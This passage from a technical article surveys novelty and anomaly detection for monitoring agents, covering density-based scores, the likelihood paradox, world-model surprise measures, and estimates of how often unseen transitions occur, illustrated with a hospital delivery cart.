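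Scoring a whole trace can also hide a single bad step. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first represented each run of a language-model agent by the average of its steps' embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network computes to represent an input. In a 20-step run, one odd step makes up only 5% of this average. Three standard anomaly detectors all failed on these averages, with F1 scores (which combine precision with the share of anomalies caught) below 0.70.

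### How the scores work

An autoregressive model predicts each part of an input from the parts before it, as a language model predicts the next word. Its score is

−log p(x) = −Σ_d log p(x_d | x_1, …, x_{d−1}).

A normalizing flow uses an invertible network f to turn the input into a point z = f(x) that should look like Gaussian noise:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|.

The first term is the log-density of the noise. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around x. Both kinds of model give true densities, or true probabilities if the data consist of symbols.

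Flow matching trains a continuous version of a flow, which moves points gradually between data and noise. Its volume term adds up tiny expansions along the path and is hard to estimate in many dimensions. Xu and colleagues therefore leave it out and score an observation by the squared length of its noise vector, ‖z‖². This latent-norm score did best overall in their robot tests, but it is not a density over observations because it omits the volume term.

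Another option is to measure the distance to stored examples. If μ is the mean of the stored embeddings and Σ their covariance, the Mahalanobis distance of a new embedding e is

D(e) = √((e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)).

This score ranks inputs exactly as a single Gaussian fitted to the embeddings would, so it is a density score only if one Gaussian describes the embeddings well. Agia found it more stable than the distance to the nearest one, five or ten examples. To set the threshold, Agia compares each normal run only with the others. Otherwise every observation would have near-identical neighbors from its own run, and the threshold would be too low.

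The last two scores don't estimate a density at all. An autoencoder compresses an input and rebuilds it as x̂, and the score is the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes versions for sequences, including one that takes in the apparent motion across a window of video frames. Random network distillation (RND) uses a network g with random, frozen weights and trains a second network f_θ to copy its outputs on familiar data. The score is

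s(x) = ‖f_θ(x) − g(x)‖,

which should be large where f_θ had no practice. Nothing guarantees this, since f_θ may happen to copy g well on new inputs too, and Xu and colleagues note that such methods can be sensitive to the network's design.

### Why the likeliest reading may never occur

High density doesn't mean that an input is common. Suppose the cart has 1,000 sensors whose readings are independent, each with a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The log-density of a set of readings x is

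log p(x) = −500 log(2π) − ‖x‖²/2.

The density is highest at the center, where every sensor gives its average reading. But the square of each of the 1,000 readings averages 1, so their sum, ‖x‖², is usually close to 1,000, and a typical sample lies about √1,000 ≈ 31.6 from the center. Its log-density is about 1,000/2 = 500 nats lower than the center's, where one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in density. The center is therefore about 10²¹⁷ times denser than a typical sample.

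Even so, samples almost never land near the center, because that region has so little volume. The volume of a thin shell at radius r grows as r⁹⁹⁹ while the density falls as e^(−r²/2), and their product peaks at a radius of about 31.6. About 95% of samples lie between 30.2 and 33.0. The chance of one landing within half the typical radius is less than 1 in 10¹³⁸. If all 1,000 sensors gave their exact average, the cause would probably be a fault such as a loose cable, but a likelihood monitor would rate the reading as the most normal one possible.

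Typicality avoids this by treating a likelihood that is too high as suspicious too. It compares an input's −log p(x) with the entropy H, which is the average of −log p(x) over samples from the model. An input is typical if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε.

For the 1,000 sensors, this condition becomes ½ |1,000 − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε. The typical inputs form a thin shell that excludes the center, where the left side of the condition is 500 nats. The latent-norm score ‖z‖² has the same weakness as plain likelihood, since a noise vector at the center gets the best possible score.

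### Unfamiliar images with high likelihoods

A density model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones, though until the late 2010s many researchers expected such models to flag unfamiliar inputs reliably. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) with a normalizing flow called Glow. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on new CIFAR-10 images and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where lower numbers mean higher likelihood, the new CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the model scored a house number as about 3,300 bits more likely, on average, than a new CIFAR-10 image.

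The same thing happened with an autoregressive model and a variational autoencoder, which gives a lower bound on the likelihood. A flow trained on house numbers instead gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods, as it should. Images of a single color had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The researchers traced the effect partly to variance. House numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less, so they sit nearer the center of the distribution. Making an image grayer also raised its likelihood. By the same logic, a sheet draped over the cart's camera might make the view look more familiar to the model.

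Later work added other explanations. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that flows mostly learn to predict pixels from neighboring pixels. A flow trained on pictures of clothing could therefore predict the pixels of a handwritten digit, although it had never seen one. The researchers also prove that, for any bounded density model, another exists that gives the same values to all the training data and arbitrarily high values to any chosen set of unfamiliar inputs. So a good fit to the cart's log can't by itself determine the ramp's score, which depends on the assumptions built into the model. On tables of higher-level features, flows did give familiar data higher likelihoods than unfamiliar data, which is more encouraging for the cart's speed, load and tilt than for its camera.

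*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) builds on an explanation in terms of entropy. If P is the familiar distribution, Q the unfamiliar one and p_θ the model, the gap between their average log-likelihoods is

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P),

where KL measures how badly the model fits each distribution. A monitor needs the gap to be positive. Even if the model fits Q much worse than P, the gap can be negative when Q is simple and has a much lower entropy. The paper's repair raises the entropy of unfamiliar inputs, and it restored the expected order on ten pairs of image datasets.

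It was still unclear why a model that assigns such high density to house numbers never generates any. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain this by noting that probability is density times volume. Simple images vary in fewer independent directions, so the model can give them a very high density on a region so thin that it contains almost no probability. This is compatible with Kirichenko and colleagues' account, which suggests why the thin region includes house numbers in particular. *Resultant* (2024), however, describes the fundamental reasons as unresolved.

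### A perfect density still depends on the coordinates

It might seem that a good enough model would solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that it would not, because a density changes with the way the data are written down. If an invertible function f re-expresses the data, the new density is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det(∂f/∂x)|.

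Suppose the cart's speed v has a density of 0.5 at 0.1 m/s and 1.5 at 1 m/s, so the higher speed looks three times as normal. Another engineer instead records stopping distance, which is v² in meters if the cart brakes at 0.5 m/s². Converting from speed to distance divides each density by 2v, which gives 2.5 for the slow cart and 0.75 for the fast one. The slow cart now looks more than three times as normal. Both engineers have perfect densities for the same cart, but their monitors rank the two moments by strangeness in opposite order.

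Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak assumptions, a suitable change of coordinates gives every point the same density. Neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test can then identify any outlier. They acknowledge that engineers rarely choose coordinates to defeat a monitor. But engineers also choose cameras, filters and data formats without anomaly detection in mind, so a score that works with one sensor format may fail with another.

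Probabilities of discrete symbols don't change in this way, but they depend on how somebody divided the data into symbols. For a language-model agent, that includes how the text is split into tokens. Le Lan and Dinh consider this division a more open way to build in prior knowledge. For example, an engineer can at least inspect the abstract states of a finite-state monitor.

### What the repairs assume

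Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned typicality into a test for batches of M inputs. It raises an alarm if

|(1/M) Σ_m −log p(x_m) − H| > ε,

with H estimated from the training data and ε from held-out normal data. Using Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, with about 1% false alarms. It assumes that unfamiliar inputs have a different average likelihood, which isn't always true. When Glow had learned from photographs of celebrities, CIFAR-10 images had almost the same likelihoods as new celebrity photographs, and the test could not separate them.

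The test also assumes that a batch's inputs are independent and come from one source, but consecutive readings from the cart are not independent. Collecting a batch also takes too long. The cart enters the ramp at step 12, so a batch of ten ramp readings would be complete only at step 21, four steps after the collision.

A likelihood ratio compares the main model with a background model:

LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x).

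*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) trains the background model p_θ₀ on the same data with some of the values, typically 10% to 20%, randomly replaced. The noise destroys meaningful patterns but keeps general features, such as how much of an image is black. The method assumes that an input divides into background and meaningful content, and that both models fit the background equally well. The correction factors cancel, so the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the coordinates. But as Le Lan and Dinh point out, choosing a background amounts to explicitly guessing how anomalies are distributed.

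Ren and colleagues also tested the ratio on bacterial DNA sequences. The familiar sequences came from classes discovered before 2011, and the unfamiliar ones from classes discovered after 2016. Plain likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.626, largely because it followed the share of G and C in a sequence. The ratio raised this to 0.755. They tuned the background model on other unfamiliar examples, from bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016.

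Kamkari and colleagues retested several repairs, including on pairs of datasets where plain likelihood already works. Their own method uses two thresholds, and an input passes only if it has a high likelihood and the model's density around it extends in enough independent directions. Complexity correction adjusts the likelihood for how well an image compresses. The figures are AUROCs:

| Model and score | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on house numbers | Trained on house numbers, tested on CIFAR-10 |
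|---|---|---|
| Flow, likelihood | 0.063 | 0.987 |
| Flow, likelihood ratio | 0.299 | 0.302 |
| Flow, complexity correction | 0.835 | 0.771 |
| Flow, two thresholds | 0.936 | 0.987 |
| Diffusion, likelihood | 0.064 | 0.996 |
| Diffusion, reconstruction error | 0.876 | 0.984 |

The likelihood ratio failed to fix the hard pair and ruined the result on the easy one. Ren and colleagues had reported 0.931 on the hard pair with an autoregressive model, so whether the ratio helps seems to depend heavily on the model. The two-threshold figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best two thresholds at each false-positive rate, which a builder couldn't identify without unfamiliar examples. Reconstruction error did far better than the true density from the same diffusion model, though it relied on a separate network pre-trained on other images.

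Ensemble scores rely on separately trained models giving different likelihoods to unfamiliar inputs. One such score is the average log-likelihood across the models minus its variance. In Ren and colleagues' tests with five models, it reached only 0.221 with clothing as the familiar images and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar ones. On bacteria it reached 0.628, about the same as a single model. Nalisnick and colleagues found in 2018 that averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference. If all the models share a bias toward simple images, they will all make the same error.

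*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a newer benchmark for brain recordings, includes density of states estimation (DoSE), a method that doesn't rely on likelihood alone. DoSE calculates three statistics for each input: its log-likelihood, the log-density of its noise vector and its volume term. It then fits a second density to these statistics on held-out normal data. An input can therefore count as unfamiliar because its likelihood is unusually high, or because its statistics are ordinary individually but unusual in combination. DoSE assumes that unfamiliar inputs have an unusual value for at least one statistic or an unusual combination of values.

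A density model can also score features instead of raw inputs. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on features from an image classifier. AUROCs were close to 100% for flows trained on house numbers or celebrity faces, and 73% for the hard case of a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* applies RND to the features the robot's own policy uses, on the grounds that anomalies there are more likely to affect its actions. Because it reuses the policy's frozen encoder, RND needs few training runs.

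A density model can detect a new situation only if its features preserve what makes the situation new. If the features come from a policy that treats a ramp like the rest of the corridor, the monitor would miss the ramp, as it would with states built from Q-values. Raw readings would include the ramp's tilt, but they would also include irrelevant changes, such as new posters on the walls.

### A test on agents' state sequences

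Most of these results come from single images, but a trace also shows what follows each action. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares detectors on agents trained by trial and error. Across three sets of results, Mahalanobis distance, a kernel density estimate (which places a small bump of probability on each stored example) and an autoencoder over states all scored between 0.50 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. The error of a model that predicts the next state scored between 0.69 and 0.87, probably because a change in dynamics, such as the cart's worn brake, can leave each state looking normal.

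## What does a world model's surprise reveal, and how soon?

A world model can predict how fast the cart should be rolling after it brakes, so a monitor that uses one can detect a worn brake. Most of the monitors below build on Dreamer, a family of recurrent world models that researchers use to train agents on predicted experience. At each time step t, such a model does three things:

1. It updates its history state, a list of numbers that summarizes the run so far, from the previous history, the previous latent state and the last action: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).
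2. From the history alone, it predicts the current latent state, which is a compressed description of the present situation. The prediction is a distribution, p(z_t | h_t).
3. When the observation x_t arrives, a second network computes an updated distribution for the latent state, q(z_t | h_t, x_t).

In DreamerV2, part of the latent state consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. Training teaches the model to rebuild the observation from h_t and z_t, and brings the prediction p and the updated distribution q closer together. On runs like those in the log, p and q end up close, so a large gap between them may mean that something new has happened.

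### Three measures of surprise

Suppose the model predicts that the cart will be moving at 1.0 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the sensor then measures 0.6. The prediction error is 0.4 m/s. Surprisal is the outcome's negative log-likelihood under the prediction. For a Gaussian prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

−log p(x) = log(σ√(2π)) + (x − μ)² / (2σ²).

The second term is 0.4² / (2 × 0.1²) = 8, so the reading's surprisal is 8 nats higher than that of a reading of exactly 1.0, and its density is about 3,000 times lower. If the model had predicted a standard deviation of 0.4, the same error would have added only half a nat, so prediction error alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

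Bayesian surprise measures how far the observation moved the distribution over the latent state. It is the KL divergence from the prediction to the updated distribution:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_z q(z) log [q(z) / p(z)].

Suppose only 10% of the variance in the predicted speed reading comes from sensor noise, and the rest from uncertainty about the cart's true speed. The reading of 0.6 then means that the cart has almost certainly slowed down, and the Bayesian surprise is 7.9 nats. If 99% of the variance is sensor noise, the reading says little about the true speed, and the Bayesian surprise is only 0.08 nats, although the surprisal is the same. When the update is exact, the two measures are related by

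−log p(x) = KL(q‖p) − E_q[log p(x | z)],

where the last term is the misfit that remains after the update. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) makes the same distinction for Gaussian models: the variance behind surprisal includes measurement noise, and the variance behind Bayesian surprise does not.

### Before or after the action

All three measures need the outcome, so if the cart's brake wears out overnight, none of them can change until the cart brakes and the next speed reading arrives. The alarm therefore comes at least one step after the first action that the change affects. On the ramp, it can't come before step 12, as with a finite-state monitor.

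*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses a world model made of explicit rules, each with a condition, an action and an effect, and a broken rule signals a change. In one of the paper's grid worlds, a door that used to open with a yellow key now opens only with a blue one. Nothing looks different, so the agent has to try a key to find out. In another, lava that used to end the run becomes safe, but an agent that avoids lava might never discover this.

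A monitor can compute the disagreement between models before the system acts, because the calculation needs only the current state and a proposed action. Suppose five models predict that the cart's speed after it releases the brake on the ramp will be 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.3 m/s. These predictions have a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, which the monitor can send to the cart as a warning before it moves. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes methods that use such disagreement for planning and exploration.

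It is less certain how well disagreement tracks the real error. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.678 between the two when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 when they were random. Disagreement was informative near the training data but almost useless further away, where it matters most for a novelty monitor. The size of the disagreement can also be misleading. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested a robotic world model's predictions 100 steps ahead. The intervals around these predictions should have contained the true value 68% of the time, but did so only 15% of the time, even with independently trained models.

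Low disagreement among predictors late in a long forecast is also weak evidence of safety. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) started Dreamer-type models from unfamiliar states in four simulated control tasks and had them predict 50 steps ahead, using each prediction as the input to the next. Disagreement among five predictors began high but soon fell to the level for familiar states, while the error in the predicted body positions accumulated. The forecasts had drifted back to states that the training data covered well. A model of the cart could similarly start on the ramp and, a few steps later, predict an ordinary corridor.

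### A novelty bound without a threshold

Zollicoffer and colleagues built a monitor on Bayesian surprise in DreamerV2 that needs no hand-tuned threshold. They compare the model's normal output with what it produces from an empty history, h₀. An observation counts as normal if

KL[q(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] ≤ KL[q(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[q(z|h,x) ‖ q(z|h₀,x)].

The left side is the Bayesian surprise, which is the information lost by leaving out the observation. The right side is the information lost by leaving out both the history and the observation, minus the information lost by leaving out only the history. Suppose these three losses are 0.5, 12 and 2 nats in a corridor. The surprise of 0.5 is below the limit of 12 − 2 = 10, so the monitor raises no alarm. In a strange situation, the history is a poor predictor and the observation alone is hard to interpret, so the losses might be 9, 12 and 8. The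 surprise of 9 exceeds the limit of 4, and the monitor raises an alarm. A negative limit always triggers an alarm, because the surprise is a KL divergence and can't be negative.

The limit thus comes from the model itself and changes at every step. But Zollicoffer and colleagues note that the inequality can fail even when nothing is new, because KL divergence is not a true distance.

They trained agents in normal environments, then moved them to 41 altered versions without retraining and recorded 300 episodes in each. In MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, they removed or jammed a door, added lava, teleported the agent or reversed its movement commands. In four Atari games, they changed features such as the cars' appearance, the enemies and the gravity. In DeepMind Control, a set of simulated robots, they altered body parts, friction or joint damping, or added noise to the camera images.

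They mainly compared the bound with Danesh and Fern's ensemble method, which they tuned for each environment. In every unaltered environment, the bound's false-positive rate was about 1% or less. The ensemble's rate averaged 27.5% on the robots and 30.8% on the Atari games. The table shows some of the best and worst results, with delays measured in steps from when the change first became observable.

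| Change | Bound: delay | Bound: AUROC | Ensemble: delay | Ensemble: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: movement reversed | ≤ 0.01 | 0.991 | 2.34 | 0.890 |
| Freeway: cars become invisible | ≤ 0.01 | ≥ 0.99 | 2.87 | 0.938 |
| Seaquest: gravity increases | 45.8 | 0.949 | 157.3 | 0.390 |
| Boxing: one arm stops working | 52.6 | 0.708 | 347.5 | 0.505 |
| Walker: slightly longer thighs | ≤ 0.01 | ≥ 0.99 | 8.11 | 0.743 |
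| Cartpole: heavier pole | 51.9 | 0.799 | 6.20 | 0.915 |
| Quadruped: damping raised by 1 | 89.8 | 0.512 | 94.3 | 0.426 |
| Quadruped: damping raised by 2 | 112.9 | 0.507 | 103.0 | 0.489 |

The bound often detected a change almost at once, but in Boxing it took an average of 52.6 steps after the agent first tried to use the disabled arm. The quadruped results are worse, with AUROCs barely above chance. Extra joint damping is much like the cart's worn brake, and a world model should be most useful for such changes. Perhaps the damping altered each step so little that one-step predictions stayed nearly right.

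The ensemble was much quicker on Cartpole, but its false-positive rate there was as high as 68%, and a monitor that often raises false alarms will also raise one soon after any change. The type of world model also mattered. With a transformer-based model instead of DreamerV2, the bound detected the three Freeway changes in 2.8 to 13.4 steps.

Zollicoffer and colleagues also checked whether the policy became less certain of its actions when the world model's surprise was high. The relationship was weak, so the policy's confidence would not have been a good substitute for the world model's surprise. None of these tests measured whether surprise can warn of a change in advance, since every alarm came after the change had happened.

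### Ordinary places that the policy never visited

In another MiniGrid test, the researchers disabled the goal, so that reaching it no longer ended the task. They counted a transition as novel only if it involved this fake goal. The bound's accuracy was just 0.49, and the ensemble's was 0.21.

The cause was the agent's habits. It had learned to walk from the left side of the map, through a door, to a goal on the right, and had no reason to look back. Once the goal stopped working, it turned around and saw the other side of the door. That view had always been possible, but the world model had learned only from what the agent saw on its usual path, so the monitor flagged the view as new. When the researchers trained the agent from both sides of the map, accuracy rose to 0.91.

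The first monitor's alarm at the back of the door was correct if "novel" means an unseen region, but wrong if it means a change in the environment. The hospital could expect similar alarms, which would be benign novelty, whenever a blocked corridor sent the cart down a familiar route in the opposite direction. Broader exploration would prevent many of these alarms, but logs of normal deliveries can't provide it, so somebody would have to let the cart wander or build a simulator.

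### When a new place looks predictable

Surprise can also fail to flag a new situation. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, trained four kinds of world model in a maze, then opened a door to a previously sealed room with the same wall textures as the rest of the maze. Ordinary Bayesian surprise gave AUROCs of 0.24, 0.52, 0.27 and 0.37, so for three of the four models, surprise tended to be lower in the new room than in familiar places. Familiar walls are easy to predict, even in a new arrangement. The test used the raw KL divergence without Zollicoffer and colleagues' bound, so it doesn't show how well that bound would have worked.

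Wen and colleagues changed the model to estimate how much evidence supports each prediction. If S is the evidence for a given state and action, their measure of doubt is

u = W / (W + S),

with W = 2. A standard DreamerV3 model in effect uses S = 198 for every transition, including those it has never met, which fixes the doubt at 0.01. The new training method reduces S wherever observed transitions don't support it. At S = 2, for example, the doubt is 0.5. This raised the AUROC for the new room to between 0.77 and 0.96.

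Like disagreement, doubt depends only on the current state and the proposed action, so it can be computed before the agent acts. In a simulation, doubt crossed its alarm level before each of 20 consecutive falls, eight steps ahead in the example shown. The entropy of the prediction gave no alarm before any of them. These are among the better results for warning before a failure, though 20 falls are a small sample.

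The researchers also made an agent in the maze turn around after three doubtful frames in a row. Of 145 such turns, 143 happened inside a changed room. In one run, the agent reached its goal in 190 steps instead of 362 because it turned back from a dead end with repainted walls. The new paint was harmless, though, and turning back saved time only because the repainted area happened to be a dead end. The same rule could have turned the agent back from a repainted shortcut.

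### The noisy television

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) describes a thought experiment in which an agent earns reward for its prediction errors. If the agent finds a television showing static, it keeps watching because it can never predict the next frame. In a monitor, this noisy-television problem causes false alarms. The prediction error would be large every time the cart passed a television in a waiting room, even if the log contained hundreds of trips past it.

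Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty helps a monitor interpret surprise. A fair coin has a surprisal of 0.69 nats on every flip. Under a model that has learned the odds, the expected surprisal is also 0.69 nats, so a monitor can subtract it, leaving zero. Bayesian surprise in a Dreamer model is harder to remove. The model predicts heads and tails with equal probability, and the updated latent state records which one came up, so the KL divergence is 0.69 nats every time.

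A KL divergence between distributions over the model's parameters, by contrast, shrinks as the model learns. After 1,000 flips, one more changes the estimate of the coin's bias by only about 0.0005 nats on average. This version responds to what the model can still learn, which is what a novelty monitor needs, but it is hard to compute for a large network. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) instead estimates the aleatoric part of the prediction error and subtracts it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards an agent for improvement in its predictions, but this works only while the model is still learning, and a deployed monitor's model is usually fixed.

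In *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024), agents explored a maze where they could switch on a noisy television at any time. An agent with a curiosity reward based on disagreement between models did no better than one with no curiosity reward. Disagreement should have helped, since models trained on enough static will all predict the same average gray. The paper's own method, which stores past surprises and rewards only new kinds of surprise, raised the average return from 0.85 to about 0.9. *CIG* (2026) uses a similar trap, in which the agent's own action refreshes the noise. The cart does something like this whenever it calls the lift and starts another unpredictable wait.

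Separating the two uncertainties perfectly would still leave some errors unexplained. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* lists two further sources of error: training may fail to find the best fit, and the model may be too simple or lack necessary information. For example, the lift wait might look random only because the cart can't tell who else is calling the lift.

Noise can also be new, as when a camera starts to fail. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, found that Bayesian surprise in DreamerV3 grew with the amount of noise they injected into an agent's sensors. They then had the agent use only the combination of sensors with the least surprise, which made simulated vehicles more robust to sensor failures. But surprise alone doesn't distinguish a broken sensor from a working one in a new place. On the ramp, the same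 rule might switch off the cart's tilt sensor, because its reading would be the one that contradicted the prediction.

### Surprise in larger video models

Researchers have also looked for surprise in models trained on large video datasets, often using a method from infant psychology that compares responses to possible and impossible events. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which introduces a small world model trained directly on pixels, reports higher surprise when an object teleports than in unaltered runs.

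In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested whether a video model's prediction error depends on whether an event is physically possible. They gave V-JEPA 2, a large video model from Meta, simulated clips of a ball falling toward either a solid platform or a gap. In each setting, the ball either stopped at platform height, which is possible only with the platform, or kept falling, which is possible only with the gap. The model's average prediction error was higher for stopping in both settings, so it depended on how the ball moved rather than on whether that motion was possible. A threshold set on separate clips flagged about 69% of the possible events, including every clip of the ball stopping on the platform.

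Changes in appearance also affected the prediction error. On another set of videos, a color shift throughout the clip lowered the error, while repeating a single frame tended to raise it. The model's internal representations contained some physical information that prediction error captured poorly. A simple classifier trained on these representations distinguished possible from impossible events with 58% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

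Averaging surprise over the whole image may be part of the problem. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) compared two surprise scores for an early version of a model trained on video from young children's head-mounted cameras. The overall score averaged surprise over everything the model predicted after the impossible event began, while the local score covered only the parts of the image where the event was visible. Of 150 pairs of clips, the impossible clip had the higher overall score in 66 and the higher local score in 71. The two scores gave different results for 43 pairs, or 28.7%. A porter stepping out from behind a bed may fill only a small part of the cart's camera image, so an overall average could hide the surprise there. But a monitor couldn't compute the local score the same way, because Xu and Cai located each event by comparing the impossible clip with a matching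 possible one, and a real run has no matching clip for comparison.

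## What can past traces prove about situations they do not contain?

The monitor learns from the same 200 runs whichever of the three designs the hospital chooses. Those runs contain evidence of how often the cart will meet a new situation, but they can't show what the new situations will be.

### How often something new will turn up

The evidence lies in the transitions that occurred only once. Say the log has 12 of them among its 4,000 steps. The Good–Turing estimate, which dates from 1953, puts the missing mass at

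M = φ₁ / n,

where φ₁ is the number of transitions that occurred exactly once and n is the total number of steps. Here M = 12/4,000, so each new step has about a 0.3% chance of being a transition that isn't in the log. Over a 20-step run, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.997²⁰, or about 5.8%.

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain why the number of transitions that occur only once can estimate how often new ones will appear. If we remove one step from the 4,000-step log and the other 3,999 don't contain the same transition, that step would have been new to a monitor fitted to the rest. Repeating this for every step gives exactly 12 new transitions, the ones that occur only once. These are worth counting before cleaning the log. Cho and colleagues drop most of them when they build their automata, so an estimate made afterwards would be close to zero.

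The same reasoning also covers rare transitions. If another 20 transitions occurred exactly twice, the chance that the next step is a transition the log contains at most once is (12 + 2 × 20)/4,000, or 1.3%.

Good–Turing assumes that every step is an independent draw, but the cart's steps depend on one another. Suppose the cart once waited six steps outside a locked storeroom. The log then contains that wait six times, so the estimate treats it as well established, although it occurred in only one run. Pananjady and colleagues analyze an extreme case, a system that usually stays in its current state and jumps to one of a vast number of other states with probability p at each step. When p is 5%, Good–Turing gives a missing mass of at most 5% on average, while the true figure can be above 75%. A longer log doesn't fix the error if the number of states is large enough relative to the log's length.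 An older work on language modeling, *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, found the estimate inexact for word sequences in a million words of text and tentatively attributed this to the same cause, since neighboring sequences overlap.

Pananjady and colleagues propose a correction, WingIt, that removes a window of neighboring steps along with each step before checking the rest of the log. The window has to be longer than the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the starting point stops mattering. The mean squared error is then of the order of the mixing time divided by n, up to a logarithmic factor. If the cart's mixing time were 20 steps, its 4,000 steps would be worth only about 200 independent ones. In practice nobody knows the mixing time exactly, and the proof doesn't cover a window that the engineer tunes on the same data.

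The cart's log allows a simpler version because it consists of separate runs. The engineer can leave out one run at a time and count how many runs contain a transition that no other run has. If only the 12 once-only transitions are confined to a single run, the result depends on how they are spread. If they come from 12 different runs, then 12 of 200 runs (6%) would have contained something new, which is close to the 5.8% above. If they all come from three runs, the figure is 1.5%.

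None of these figures shows where the novelty will occur or how bad it will be. The 5.8% might consist almost entirely of harmless detours. The ramp, at one run in a thousand, would contribute only about 0.1 percentage points, and nothing if it shares an abstract state with a corridor. The estimate also applies only while the process stays the same. If the hospital reopens the old wing, the log's 12 rare transitions can't be used to estimate how often the cart will be sent there.

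### How many runs cover the ordinary transitions

An engineer might instead ask how long the log has to be before it contains every transition that matters. Cho and colleagues give a bound for this. Let the process have r transitions, each of which appears in a run with probability at least p, and let the runs be independent. The chance that N runs all miss a given transition is at most (1 − p)^N, which is no more than e^(−Np). The chance that they miss at least one of the r transitions is no more than the sum of the individual chances, r e^(−Np). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

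N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ).

For SWE-agent, a coding agent, the automaton has r = 51 transitions. With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 100 × ln(1,020), or about 693 runs. Cho and colleagues found that dependence between traces raised the number needed by about 11% on average.

Given the number of runs in a log, the same formula shows how common a transition must be for the log to cover it reliably. If the cart's process also had 51 transitions, 200 runs would be enough, at the same 95% confidence, to include every transition that appears in at least 3.5% of runs. Even 693 runs have about a 50% chance of missing a transition that appears in one run in a thousand, and covering such transitions at 95% confidence would take about 6,900 runs.

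The weak point is p. It depends on the rarest transition in the whole process, which may never have been recorded, so the log can't supply it. An engineer who estimates p from the rarest transition in the log is assuming that nothing rarer exists. It is safer to read the result as meaning that the log probably contains everything that happens in at least 1% of runs.

### Why normal runs alone can't fix the boundary

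A more ambitious goal for a monitor is to infer every run the cart can produce, including those it hasn't produced yet. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that this is impossible in general. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) sets out the argument in terms of languages, where a language is a set of sequences. A learner receives sequences one at a time, all from the same unknown language, and every sequence in that language eventually appears. After each one the learner names a language, and it succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the right one.

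Gold's premise is that the languages that might be the true one include an endless chain, each containing all of the previous one and more, plus the union of the whole chain. The cart's waits at the lift fit this pattern. Let L₁ be the set of runs in which the cart waits at most one step, L₂ the set in which it waits at most two, and so on, and let L∞ be the set in which it can wait any finite number of steps.

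Suppose an opponent tries to fool the learner by presenting runs from L₁ until the learner settles on L₁, then adding two-step waits until it settles on L₂, and so on. A learner that always follows never stops changing its guess, so it fails on L∞. But if it jumps to L∞ after seeing waits of up to, say, seven steps, the opponent can simply never present a longer wait. The learner's guess is then too large, and no example will correct it because, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) notes, positive examples never contradict a guess that is too large. A monitor that relies on such a guess will stay silent in some cases where it should raise an alarm.

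Researchers often take the theorem to prove more than it does, and Johnson describes several of these misreadings. The difficulty of learning doesn't depend on how complicated the languages are. Even an infinite collection is easy to learn if no two of its languages share a sequence, because the first example identifies the right one. But if the collection contains the chain, giving the learner a bias or a better memory doesn't help.

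Cho and colleagues cite Gold as the reason they don't try to recover the process behind an agent's traces, only which symbol can directly follow which. With 42 symbols there are at most 1,764 such pairs, so there are finitely many possible answers and they can't form an endless chain. Enough traces will show every pair that occurs, but they won't show when the list is complete. Gold's standard also requires a perfect answer, and a learner that fails to meet it can still be right about nearly all the runs the cart will ever make.

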